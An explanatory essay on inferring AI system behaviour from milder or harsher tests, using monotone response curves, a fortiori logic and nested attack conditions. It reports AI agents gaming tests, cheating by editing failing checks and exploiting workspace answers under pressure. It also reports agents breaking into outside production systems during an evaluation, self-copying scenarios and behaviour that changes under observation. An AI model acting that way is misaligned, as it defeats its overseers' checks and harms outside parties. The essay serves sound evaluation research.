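# Extrapolating AI system behaviour from weaker to stronger test conditions

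## What makes one test of an AI system more demanding than another

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems before release, usually under conditions that differ from those of real use. Some tests are milder, such as giving an agent that will work for days only an hour in a practice environment. Others are harsher, as when testers threaten a model with shutdown or attack it more persistently than most customers would. People often reason *a fortiori* ("with stronger reason") from these tests, inferring that a system that fails under mild conditions will also fail under harsher ones, and that a system that passes under harsh conditions will also pass under milder ones. This assumes that a system never goes from failing to passing as conditions become more demanding. Checking that assumption requires first defining "more demanding", which is harder for AI systems than it sounds.

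For example, a company wants to use a coding agent, a language model that reads, writes and runs code on its own, for urgent repairs. It worries that a tight deadline will make the agent cheat. When one of the program's automatic checks fails, the agent might edit the check, or add a special case that satisfies it, without fixing the fault. The company defines five levels of deadline pressure: no deadline (level 1), a month (level 2), a week (level 3), a day (level 4) and an hour (level 5). Levels 4 and 5 arise only in live outages, with real customers waiting, and the company cannot stage those safely. It therefore tests levels 1 to 3, but must decide whether to use the agent at level 5.

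The *test conditions* are everything about a test that evaluators can vary while the system stays the same: task, inputs, tools, incentives, attacker and apparent stakes. *Test strength* is how demanding the conditions are on one named scale, here the deadline. The *target conditions* are the ones somebody wants a conclusion about, here level 5, and the *effect* is the outcome the evaluators track, here cheating. The *response curve* gives the probability p(s) of the effect at each test strength s. The curve is *monotone* if the effect never becomes less likely as strength rises, meaning that p(s) ≤ p(t) whenever s is a lower level than t.

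Suppose two such agents cheat at these invented rates. The first cheats in 5% of sessions at level 1, then in 10%, 20%, 35% and 55% at levels 2 to 5. The second also starts with 5%, 10% and 20%, but drops to 12% at level 4 and 6% at level 5, perhaps because an agent with an hour left stops looking for ways round the check and hands in whatever it has. The company's three tests, at levels 1 to 3, give identical results for both agents.

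Psychologists have described hill-shaped curves of this kind before. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of research on human programmers, lists a curved relation between arousal and performance as one of the field's two main ideas about time pressure. *StressPrompt* (2024) reported something similar for language models, which performed best under moderately stressful prompts. Its evidence is thin, though. In one example, a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 0.04 to 2.93, which is still very poor. Both papers also concern task performance, and a curve for cheating could look quite different.

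### Four scales

The most familiar scale is task difficulty: more steps, more obscure knowledge, more hours of work for a skilled person. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, turns it into a formula. In the version used by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is a positive number that sets how sharply success gives way to failure, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. If b goes up while θ and a stay fixed, success can only become less likely. Failure is therefore monotone in difficulty, but by stipulation. No single choice of θ and a describes a system that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones.

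Attack effort is how hard somebody tries to make the system misbehave. It increases with the number of attempts and with the number and skill of the attackers. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in the files that a coding agent reads, and a more determined attacker would rewrite the instructions after every failure.

Pressure and incentive cover anything that makes a forbidden action more attractive or a permitted one less so. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually detailed scale of pressure to test whether agents will use forbidden tools. It divides pressure into six kinds, such as time, money and threats to the agent's continuation, and each kind into five components with graded levels. The deadline component, for example, runs from more than six months to less than sixty minutes. An agent receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure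 in one session, and the session ends when it first uses the forbidden tool. This is a good way to find the level of pressure at which an agent first uses the tool, but it does not yield a response curve in the sense above, because the cumulative share of sessions in which the agent has used the tool cannot fall from one level to the next.

Numbered levels can also hide changes of kind. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, put workplace dilemmas to models at five levels: no pressure, time pressure, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. The order is a judgement, and no unit of measurement lies behind it. They then gave five models coding tasks in which one check contradicted the specification, so that no honest solution could pass, and used three of the five levels. Two models never cheated. The other three cheated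 in 68% of episodes with no pressure, 86% after repeated failure and 67% under threat of shutdown. Treated as steps on one scale, those figures form a hill. Treated as two separate pressures, they show that criticism for failure had an effect and the shutdown threat had none. (The breakdown was exploratory, and the effect of pressure that the researchers had registered in advance did not survive correction for multiple tests.)

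Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) met a similar difficulty in *Chasing the Public Score*. They tested coding agents whose users kept demanding a higher score on data, with the answers available in the workspace. By the fifth round of demands, agents had exploited those answers in 25% of runs at low pressure, 58.3% at medium, 75% at high and 41.7% at the highest level. Each percentage comes from twelve runs, so the drop between the top two levels is from nine runs to five and may be due to chance. If the drop is real, hostility could be the cause rather than pressure as such, because the messages at the highest level contain swearing directed at the agent, while those one level down are only insistent.

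Tests at the same level may differ in strength depending on their wording. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often small language models' factual answers collapsed under a standard script and under twelve other wordings of the same kind of pressure, written by two independent writers. The collapse rate differed from the standard script's by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Differences that large could easily obscure the difference between neighbouring levels.

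Testers also use the word "pressure" for two different things. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) separates pressure that a tester writes into the prompt from pressure that builds up during a task, as the permitted routes become slow, costly or impossible. *Lumen-bench* (2026) uses written pressure when it adds a sentence beginning "The deadline is in one hour" to a request. The company could easily give its coding agent the same sentence, but whether that would test level 5 or only a description of it depends on the remaining scale, closeness to real use.

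Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate that scale with one situation in two forms. In the questionnaire form, the model reads a short paragraph saying that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. In the form closer to real use, news of the replacement appears in a colleague's email between chat about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and nobody mentions copying. A scaffold is the software around a language model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. The scaffold also determines what the model reads and what its output can change in the world, so testing the bare model does not establish how the agent will behave.

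GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models Ozer and Nti tested, chose the improper shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. Anyone who had relied on the dilemmas to predict its behaviour in the coding episodes would have been badly misled. The two tests involved different tasks, so closeness to real use may not explain the whole difference.

### Tests with no order between them

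A realistic test is not necessarily a severe one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the well-known experiments in which models resort to blackmail or sabotage as "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". These experiments apply heavy pressure in a staged setting, whereas an ordinary week of use is real but applies little pressure. Which test is stronger depends on whether strength is measured by pressure or by realism.

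The same thing happens with scales that look easier to combine. Suppose the company grades its tests from 1 to 5 on both difficulty and deadline pressure. Test A is a simple repair due in an hour, with difficulty 2 and pressure 5. Test B is a hard repair due in a month, with difficulty 4 and pressure 2. Neither is stronger than the other. A hard repair due in an hour (4, 5) is stronger than both, and a simple one due in a month (2, 2) is weaker than both. This is called a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked. The company could force a ranking by adding the two grades, but it would be choosing how much weight to give each one, and the agent's behaviour might not match those weights.

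In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues treat extra resources as a sign of stronger time pressure, from 105% of the normal allocation to more than 2,000%, because a large increase signals an emergency. For resource deprivation, they treat the loss of processing power and memory as the increase in strength. Each choice is sensible on its own, but a test that gives an agent ten times its usual computing power is stronger on the time-pressure scale and weaker on the deprivation scale.

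Changing one feature of a test at a time helps isolate its effect on difficulty. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) contains matched versions of office tasks that share the same request, facts and correct decision. One set varies only the number of tools shown, and another varies only the format of the records, so a difference in success measures the effect of that change. This is hard to do perfectly. When the benchmark raises what it calls workflow pressure, the number of sources the agent must cite also grows from one to three.

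Pressure and closeness to real use are especially hard to separate, because a harsher test can look more staged. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a pilot by Ozer and Nti, one model with a memory of earlier conversations asked whether the questions were connected to the researcher's paper on reward hacking. Evaluators who raise the pressure may also raise evaluation awareness, and the two may push behaviour in different directions.

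### Capability and propensity

A system has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it "*tends* to do".

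A stronger test of capability demands more ability and usually makes the system fail the task, whereas a stronger test of propensity pushes harder towards some behaviour and makes the system show it. Deadline pressure does both, because a one-hour limit makes an honest repair harder to finish and a shortcut more tempting. Cheating also takes some skill, so an agent that does not cheat may be honest or may have failed to find a way to cheat. Sehwag and colleagues try to isolate propensity by giving the agent a safe tool and a forbidden one, telling it that either will finish the job, and then rigging the safe tool to return errors.

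Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that the S-shaped curve for capabilities is the wrong shape for propensities, since too much of a tendency can ruin a task as surely as too little. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. Only a system between these extremes picks the best bet. For this they multiply two S-curves:

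P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the system's level of caution, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the range that suits the task, and A is a scaling factor that brings the peak up to 1. The result is a hill. If u goes off to infinity, so that no amount of caution is too much, the formula turns back into the curve for capabilities.

The horizontal axis of this hill is the system's tendency, not the strength of the test, but test conditions can shift that tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shift it in both directions. One way to do this is with a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. If stronger and stronger prompts move a model steadily from reckless to cautious, its success at picking the best bet will rise and then fall. If the evaluators had instead tracked how often it took the certain $10, the same prompts would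 presumably have produced a curve that only rises. Whether a response is monotone can therefore depend on which effect the evaluators measure.

### Why evaluators extrapolate

Cost is one obstacle to testing every system under its target conditions, which would be simpler than inferring its behaviour from weaker tests. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues covered a single level of user pressure and took 1,326 runs and at least $18,600 in fees. To compare four levels, they cut the experiment to three of their 34 tasks and four of their 13 agents, with one run of each combination.

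Testing for rare behaviour costs more because it takes more sessions. Suppose the company can tolerate one case of cheating in 100,000 sessions. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, it needs about 300,000 sessions without a single case, because (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 is about 0.05. Chen and colleagues' runs cost roughly $14 each, so 300,000 would cost about $4.2 million. Ozer and Nti's 600 episodes cost $14.23 in total, so 300,000 would cost about $7,000. But their tasks were small exercises, such as recognising a palindrome, and tests that are cheap enough for large samples tend to be cheap because they are far from real use.

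Some tests are dangerous to run. Ozer and Nti recount that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. Ozer and Nti ran their own agents' code in disposable containers with no network access. This is prudent, but it means that their test conditions lack the network access most working agents have.

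Other target conditions do not exist yet. Sehwag and colleagues use the forbidden tools in *PropensityBench* to simulate abilities that the models lack on their own, in areas such as biology and cyberattack, and test what a model would do if it had them. Future users and uses are also unavailable to testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this among the main limits of testing before release, because systems have so many potential uses that test designers cannot anticipate every way in which one might fail. The company with the coding agent can list five deadlines, but not the tools the agent will have next year or what its engineers will routinely ask it to do by then.

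## The a fortiori argument and its positive and negative forms

A company that cannot test an agent under the tightest deadlines can still argue from the deadlines it has tested. In the *positive form* of the argument, the company infers that an effect seen under a weaker condition will also occur under a stronger one. For example, an agent that cheats with a week left will also cheat with an hour left. The *negative form* is an inference from the absence of an effect under a stronger condition to its absence under a weaker one, so an agent that stays honest with an hour left will also stay honest with a week left. Philosophers, lawyers and rabbis used both forms long before anyone tested software, and they ran into several of the same difficulties.

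### The more and the less

Aristotle gives an example of each form in the *Rhetoric* (translated in *The Complete Aristotle*). His negative example is that if even the gods are not omniscient, human beings certainly are not, because a quality that is absent where it is more likely to exist is also absent where it is less likely. His positive example is that a man who strikes his father presumably strikes his neighbours too, since men are less likely to hit their fathers. Both arguments need a ranking of cases by likelihood, which Aristotle treats as obvious. He is more careful in the *Topics* (available on IntraText), where he recommends asking whether more of a thing brings more of some quality (if pleasure is good, is a greater pleasure a greater good?) and says one "should establish this by induction", that is, by looking at cases. Later Latin writers called the argument from the lesser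 to the greater *a minore ad maius* and the argument from the greater to the lesser *a maiore ad minus*.

Rabbinic law has its own version, *kal va-chomer*, roughly "light and heavy". A standard example is a Talmudic dispute about damage by animals, given in English in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 25*. In a public place, an animal's owner pays nothing for damage by trampling and half the cost of damage by goring. On the injured party's property, the owner pays the full cost of trampling. Rabbi Tarfon argued that because the law is stricter about goring than trampling in public, it should be at least as strict about goring on the injured party's property, and so require full payment. The other Rabbis replied with a principle called *dayo*, "it is sufficient", under which the conclusion of such an argument may not go beyond the case it started from. Since the known penalty for goring was half the cost,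 the argument could establish only half payment on the injured party's property.

The rabbis found the same limit in the biblical story of Miriam. God banishes her for seven days, as long as a daughter would hide in shame if her father spat in her face, though a rebuke from God could be thought to deserve fourteen. According to the Talmud, Rabbi Tarfon accepted the limit here and rejected it only where it would leave the argument with nothing new to establish.

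According to Abraham in *The A Fortiori Argument as a Syllogism*, the limit exists because the argument shows that one case is stricter than another but not by how much, so the judges impose the minimum. Similarly, if an agent cheats in 20% of test sessions at level 3, the positive form supports a rate of at least 20% at level 5. It does not support 40%, however much more alarming the level 5 condition sounds. One of the two invented agents described earlier cheats in 55% of sessions at level 5, so "at least 20%" is true of it but would be a poor estimate. A specific estimate requires an added assumption about how steeply the rate rises between levels.

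### What "enough" assumes

Sion (2013), in *A Fortiori Logic*, a long self-published study, reduces the argument to a few schemes. The basic positive one runs:

- P is more R than Q is.
- Q is R enough to be S.
- So P is R enough to be S.

The negative scheme keeps the first premise, adds that P is not R enough to be S, and concludes that Q is not either. Suppose Jack runs faster than Jill. If Jill can run a mile in under 15 minutes, so can Jack, and if Jack can't, neither can Jill. Sion also allows P and Q to be the same thing in two states, which is the case that matters for testing. For example, P can be an agent with an hour left and Q the same agent with a week left, with R as being under pressure and S as cheating.

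The argument depends on the word "enough", which Sion defines by a threshold. Anything with at least a certain amount of R is S, and anything with less is not. He insists that without this clause the argument is invalid, because "P is more R than Q" and "Q is S" are compatible with "P is not S". A test at level 3 can show that the agent cheats at that level, but it cannot show that the pressure there is enough in Sion's sense, because that would mean the agent also cheats at every higher level. An evaluator who reports that the pressure at level 3 was "enough" to make the agent cheat may therefore assume, without noticing, that cheating never declines as pressure rises.

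Sion acknowledges that the argument depends on "a regular increase or decrease", and writes that we would not use it where a quality rises and then falls. Applying that restriction requires already knowing the shape of the curve. The company has no data at levels 4 and 5 and is trying to find out the curve's shape there.

Theorists disagree about whether a fortiori arguments prove their conclusions or only make them plausible. Martinjak and Pruś (2025), in *A Refined Concept of A Fortiori Arguments for Argumentation Theory*, count Sion among those who think the arguments are proofs, but themselves treat them as defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. They quote the case of a weak man who, after special training, lifts more than a strong one. Abraham objects to calling *kal va-chomer* a deduction because its general premise, that whatever is strict in one case is strict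 in the other, is a generalisation from a few known laws. Once this generalisation is stated as a premise, the rest is deductive, but the same step would turn an ordinary analogy into a deduction too.

Stating the assumption of monotonicity as an explicit premise removes much of the disagreement. Both the positive and negative forms of the argument are then deductively valid, and how much confidence the premise deserves is a separate, empirical question.

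### The two forms for test results

Let s and t be two test strengths, with s weaker than t, and write r for the response curve, since P will stand for the probability that a claim is true. The assumption is that r never falls:

r(s) ≤ r(t) whenever s is weaker than t.

Since r is a probability, "the effect occurs" needs a cut-off. Let c be the lowest rate that counts as the effect occurring, for example 10% of sessions. The positive form starts from a test at the weaker strength that finds r(s) ≥ c. Because r(t) is at least as large as r(s),

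r(t) ≥ r(s) ≥ c,

so the effect occurs at t as well. The negative form starts from a test at the stronger strength that finds r(t) < c. Because r(s) is no larger than r(t),

r(s) ≤ r(t) < c,

so the effect does not occur at s.

The positive and negative forms are contrapositives, like "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is not wet, it did not rain". The positive form is "if r(s) ≥ c, then r(t) ≥ c", and the negative form is "if r(t) < c, then r(s) < c". Anyone who accepts one must accept the other for the same pair of strengths and the same cut-off. A developer who relies on harsh tests to clear a system for ordinary use is therefore making the same assumption as a critic who infers from failures in a mild test that the system will do at least as badly in a harsher one.

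The assumption is also necessary if the forms are to work for every cut-off. If r falls somewhere, so that r(s) > r(t), then setting c equal to r(s) makes the premise of the positive form true and its conclusion false. For example, the second invented agent cheats in 5%, 10%, 20%, 12% and 6% of sessions at levels 1 to 5. With a cut-off of 10%, it fails at level 3, and the positive form wrongly predicts that it will fail at level 5. It passes at level 5, and the negative form wrongly predicts that it will pass at level 3. With a cut-off of 5%, the agent fails at every level, so the positive form gives the right answer despite the drop. A single argument requires only that r does not go from at or above the cut-off at s to below it at t.

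Only two of the four ways to extend a result from one strength to another follow from the assumption. The examples in the table use a cut-off of 25% and the first invented agent, whose rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 55% never fall.

| Test result | Conclusion | Does it follow if r never falls? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at the weaker strength | Effect at the stronger strength | Yes (positive form) | Fails at level 4, so fails at level 5: true |
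| No effect at the stronger strength | No effect at the weaker strength | Yes (negative form) | Passes at level 3, so passes at level 2: true |
| No effect at the weaker strength | No effect at the stronger strength | No | Passes at level 3, "so passes at level 4": false |
| Effect at the stronger strength | Effect at the weaker strength | No | Fails at level 4, "so fails at level 3": false |

The invalid transfers are contrapositives of each other, and they need the opposite assumption, that r never *rises*. Using all four transfers would require both assumptions, so r would have to be constant and the difference in strength would be irrelevant. Martinjak and Pruś report that Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, already knew that two of the four possible arguments from more and less do not establish their conclusions.

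Passing a weaker test is some evidence that the agent will pass a stronger one, which is probably why it remains tempting to infer the second from the first. Suppose the agent starts to fail at a fixed level, and before testing the company thinks levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and "never" are equally likely. The chance that it never fails is then 1 in 6. If it passes at levels 1 to 3, only level 4, level 5 and "never" remain, and the chance rises to 1 in 3. The agent is still twice as likely to fail by level 5 as not. The equal weights are invented, and a company with a long record of similar agents might start from better ones, but it would then be relying on that record, which a fortiori reasoning does not supply.

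For an unwanted effect such as cheating, tests milder than real use can show that a system is unfit but not that it is fit. The reverse is true of tests harsher than real use. A developer who dismisses an alarming result because no customer would ever push the system that hard is therefore reasoning validly, but still has to show that customers won't. The company with the coding agent has only run tests milder than level 5, so by this argument its results can give it a reason to reject the agent but never a reason to approve it.

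How widely a result applies depends on where it falls on the scale. ICAR's *A fortiori, "for a stronger reason"*, a dictionary entry from a French research laboratory, discusses a religious rule that forbids children even to say "pfff!" to their parents. Because the rule forbids the smallest act of disrespect, it also forbids harsh words and blows. Similarly, cheating at level 1 would count against the agent at all five levels, but cheating at level 4 counts against it only at levels 4 and 5.

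### Success, failure and inability

Describing the outcome as success instead of failure reverses the wording of the argument. In Sion's weightlifting example, someone who can lift 50 kilos can lift 30, so the inference about success runs from the heavier weight to the lighter one. Someone who can't lift 30 kilos can't lift 50, so the inference about failure runs from the lighter weight to the heavier one. If r(s) is the probability of failure, the probability of success is 1 − r(s). When one never falls as s increases, the other never rises.

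The Latin labels are a poor guide because the direction of a valid inference depends on the outcome being inferred. Boethius, a late Roman philosopher, illustrated the argument from the greater by saying that if a worse criminal was pardoned, a lesser one should be too. He illustrated the argument from the lesser by saying that Catiline should be punished because Gaius Gracchus was punished for less severe crimes. Martinjak and Pruś point out that both arguments use the same scale, the severity of the crime, and may be one argument applied to opposite outcomes. Similarly, passing a stronger test implies passing a weaker one, but failing the stronger test does not imply failing the weaker one. Evaluators can avoid confusion by stating whether they are inferring a pass or a failure before they state the direction of the inference.

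The flip works only between an outcome and its exact opposite. Success is not the exact opposite of cheating, because an agent can also fail honestly. For example, the second agent might finish the repair honestly in 90%, 80%, 60%, 45% and 20% of sessions at levels 1 to 5, and hand in an honest repair that does not work in 5%, 10%, 20%, 43% and 74%. It would then cheat in the remaining 5%, 10%, 20%, 12% and 6%. A fortiori arguments about honest success are sound here because it falls at every step, but those about cheating are not, because cheating rises until level 3 and then falls.

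In an *inability argument*, evaluators claim that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that serious harm would require. Suppose they worry that an agent could copy itself to outside servers. They give it a *proxy task*, a stand-in for the real task, in which the password it needs is in an open file. The agent fails anyway, so they conclude that it would also fail at the harder task of getting past a real company's defences. This is the positive form of the a fortiori argument, with *failing* as the effect.

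Here failure is the reassuring outcome, which reverses the lesson about mild and harsh tests. Failure at an easy proxy task can support the claim that the agent is safe, because it implies that the agent would fail at anything harder. Success at the easy proxy does not prove that the agent could do the real task. Failure at a proxy harder than the real task does not support a safety claim, because the agent may still manage the easier route that an actual attack would take. The argument also depends on the agent failing because it lacks the ability. If it declined to try, the test measured a propensity, and the task's difficulty may have had little to do with the result.

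### How sure the conclusion can be

Evaluators are rarely certain of the test result or of the assumption. Let A be the premise from the test, for example that the agent cheats in at least 10% of sessions at level 3. Let M be the assumption that the response is monotone, at least between the two strengths in question, and let C be the conclusion. C follows from A and M together, so it can be false only if at least one of them is false. The chance that at least one is false is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false:

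P(C is false) ≤ (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(M)).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(M) − 1.

Suppose the company is 95% sure of the test result and 80% sure that the curve does not fall between level 3 and level 5. The chance that at least one of these is wrong is at most 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.75. If the two are independent, this minimum rises only slightly, to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The real probability may be higher than either minimum, because the conclusion can be true by luck even when the curve is not monotone, as it was for the second agent with a cut-off of 5%.

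The formula helps the company decide how to spend its testing budget. More sessions at level 3 might raise its confidence in the result from 0.95 to 0.99, which would lift the minimum from 0.75 to 0.79. Even a perfect measurement would lift it only to 0.80. Raising confidence in the assumption from 0.80 to 0.95 would lift the minimum from 0.75 to 0.90. Past a certain point, the company would do better to spend its budget on evidence about the shape of the curve than on repeating the same test. It could count how often curves measured on similar agents fall, or build the stronger test so that it contains everything in the weaker one.

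Every further assumption lowers the minimum. If the company's level 3 was only a sentence in a prompt, the company must also assume that staged deadlines work like real ones. If it is 80% confident in that as well, the minimum is 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.55. Once the chances of error add up to 1 or more, the formula guarantees nothing.

A 95% confidence level from a statistical test does not necessarily mean that the premise has a 0.95 probability of being true, since that probability also depends on what else the evaluators know. P(M) is a more serious problem because its value, here 0.80, is usually somebody's judgement. Extra sessions at levels 1 to 3 would not improve that estimate, since the two invented agents differ only above those levels.

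### Questions to ask of an a fortiori argument

Argumentation theorists often attach a list of *critical questions* to a type of argument so that people can check an instance of it without formal logic. Martinjak and Pruś propose four for a fortiori arguments, and a fifth comes from Sion's warnings, namely whether the argument stays on one scale.

Sion calls changing scales "the fallacy of two middle terms", as in arguing that humans run faster than horses because they are more intelligent. He also requires all other conditions to stay the same, so that the person who lifts 50 kilos and then 30 uses the same handle on the same day. The company would break this rule if it saw the agent cheat on a hard repair due in a week and drew a conclusion about simple repairs due in an hour, since neither combination of difficulty and deadline is stronger than the other. A change of scaffold would also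 break the rule, though less visibly, for example if the agent had tools in live outages that it lacked in the test.

Martinjak and Pruś also ask whether P really has more of R than Q does. A human engineer feels more pressure with an hour left than with a week left. But if the agent finishes any repair in ten minutes, both deadlines are generous, and the company has ranked them by how they would feel to a human engineer. Where no measurement exists, Martinjak and Pruś suggest asking which of the two inferences seems more plausible. That may be good enough in a debate about criminal sentences, but people have had much less time to form intuitions about what puts a language model under pressure, so the company would be wiser to check whether the agent behaves differently at the two deadlines.

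The next question is whether Q has the property S *because of* R. If the agent cheats in 20% of sessions at level 3 and in 5% with no deadline, at most part of its cheating is due to the deadline. Perhaps one of the repairs contains a check that no honest solution can satisfy, as in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, where some models cheated often even without added pressure. Cheating of that kind may continue at level 5, but the tightness of the deadline is no reason to expect it. To find out whether the deadline causes the cheating, the company can run the same repairs with and without it and compare which ones the agent cheats on.

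A countervailing factor is another difference between the two cases that pushes the opposite way. In his analysis of Talmudic refutations, Abraham sets out Rabbi Tarfon's argument as a table of four cases, trampling and goring, each on public and private property, with three known rulings and one inferred. A special reason that applies to only one of the known cases can undo the inference. For instance, trampling is common, and making owners pay for it in public would keep people off the roads. Owners may therefore have to pay for it on private property because that is the only place where the law can prevent it. If so, that ruling would not support any conclusion about goring.

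The company could make the same mistake. Suppose it writes deadlines into the prompts of a practice environment and finds that the agent cheats more with an hour left than with a week left. It also knows how often the agent cheats in live repairs with a week left, and infers that the rate is higher in live repairs with an hour left. But engineers may read every command during a live outage and ignore the log the rest of the time. If the agent cheats less when watched, their attention could cancel the effect of the deadline.

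Finally, Martinjak and Pruś ask whether S has an upper or lower limit. In their example, Barbara is of medium height and taller than Josephine. It doesn't follow that Josephine is of medium height, because she may be short. Medium height has both an upper and a lower limit, so an a fortiori argument about it is unsafe in either direction. Cheating under a deadline may also have two limits, since it takes enough pressure to make a shortcut attractive and enough time to find one. The company cannot settle the question from its cheating rates at levels 1 to 3, but the logs of those sessions might help by showing how long the agent takes to find a shortcut. An agent that usually finds one within three minutes has plenty of time at level 5, but one that needs two hours does not.

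## The view that nested conditions guarantee the inference

The worst-case response can be proved monotone when the test conditions are *nested*, meaning that the stronger condition contains everything in the weaker one. Suppose one team of testers may hide instructions in the files that the coding agent reads, and a second team may do this and also send the agent emails. The second team can copy anything the first team tries, so its best attack is at least as damaging. For the worst case under nested conditions, the company can therefore set its confidence in the monotonicity assumption, P(M), to 1 instead of relying on someone's estimate of 0.80.

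### Why a larger set of inputs is at least as bad

Let S be the set of inputs possible under the weaker condition and T the set possible under the stronger one, with every member of S also in T. Let L(x) measure how badly the system does on input x. The claim is that

max L(x) over S ≤ max L(x) over T.

The proof is that the worst input in S is also in T, so the worst input in T is at least as bad. If an infinite set has no worst input, the same argument works with least upper bounds. The proof uses no facts about how the system works, so it holds for neural networks as well as spreadsheets.

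Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against attack, use a maximum of this kind to define robustness. In their main example, an attacker makes a small change to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The *perturbation budget* ε limits the size of the change, for instance by capping how far any pixel may move. The worst-case loss is

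E [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ],

where x is the original image, y its correct label, x′ an altered image, f the classifier, D the distance between the two images, and E the average over originals. Raising ε adds altered images around each original and removes none. The maximum therefore cannot fall for any original, and neither can the average over the same originals.

The smallest change that fools the classifier on each image determines the response curve. If those changes are 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.08 for four images, an ideal attacker succeeds on 25% of the images with a budget of 0.02, 75% with 0.05 and 100% with 0.10. A larger budget can add successes but never remove them.

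The attacker's knowledge nests in the same way. A *white-box* attacker knows the system's inner workings, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Since a white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge, robustness to every white-box attack implies robustness to every black-box attack, but not the reverse. Repeated attempts also nest, provided the attacker's first five attempts are the same whether or not five more follow. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten.

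Deadlines are not nested, because a repair due in an hour does not contain a repair due in a week. If a malicious user could pick any deadline up to a given level, the highest cheating rate they could get from the second invented agent would reach 20% at level 3 and stay there. But nobody can choose the deadline in a live outage, and the agent's cheating rate with an hour left is still 6%.

### Tasks that contain other tasks

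A parallel theorem covers task difficulty. If solving task x entails solving task x′, then

P(x) ≤ P(x′),

because every case in which the system solves x is also a case in which it solves x′. The difference between the two probabilities is the chance that the system solves x′ but not x. Suppose the coding agent finds the fault in 80% of sessions and repairs it in half of those. It completes the whole job in 40% of sessions, and no change in its skill at repairs could raise that above 80%.

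Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call this property entailment monotonicity and test it with two-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another. For example, "In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" requires knowing that Mary Shelley wrote the book and that she was born in London. The easier question, "In which city was Mary Shelley born?", supplies the first fact. A correct answer to the full question is also a correct answer to the easier one, so a coherent reasoner cannot be more confident in an answer to the full question than in the same answer to the easier one.

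The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question from a Qwen reasoning model, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. On 31.0% of questions, the model was more confident about the full question than about the easier one. With methods based on the model's own reports of its confidence, that rate was only 4.9%, but nearly all those reports were close to certainty, which left little room for one to exceed another.

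These violations do not refute the theorem. Matta and colleagues explain that a violation means either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that its sampled answers do not reflect them. Some violations may also be due to chance, since two questions with equal underlying confidence will often produce slightly different shares in samples of 16. Matta and colleagues argue against sampling noise by showing that inconsistencies grow with more samples, but those inconsistencies concern wording, not entailment. The test also measures agreement between answers, so it does not show that the model was correct more often on the harder questions.

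The experiment does show how easily evaluators can apply the theorem where it does not hold. Finding a fault and repairing it are nested events when both happen in the same session. Answering a full question in one session and an easier version in another are separate events, so a model that answers "London" to the first prompt could still answer "Bath" to the second. Evaluators who compare results from separate prompts must therefore also assume that the model behaves consistently across them.

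Inability arguments often need this assumption too. For example, the agent that could not use a password in an open file might never need to read such a file in the real task. A better proxy would give the agent the password and start it partway through the real task. Every successful attempt at the whole task must then include the steps that the proxy tests, unless the agent finds another route. But an agent that obtains the password itself may learn something useful along the way that an agent given the password would lack.

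### Using the theorem to catch faulty attacks

The theorem lets evaluators check their own attacks. If an attack succeeds less often with a larger budget, something is wrong with the measurement, because the true worst-case success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues write that in such a case "the attack is likely flawed". They developed their checks when other researchers were quickly breaking most newly proposed defences, often because the original evaluations had used weak attacks.

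Several of the checks rely on nesting. An attack that improves its input over many steps should beat one that takes a single step. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should always succeed, if only by replacing the image with one of another class. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a test shows better accuracy at that limit, it has missed attacks that must exist.

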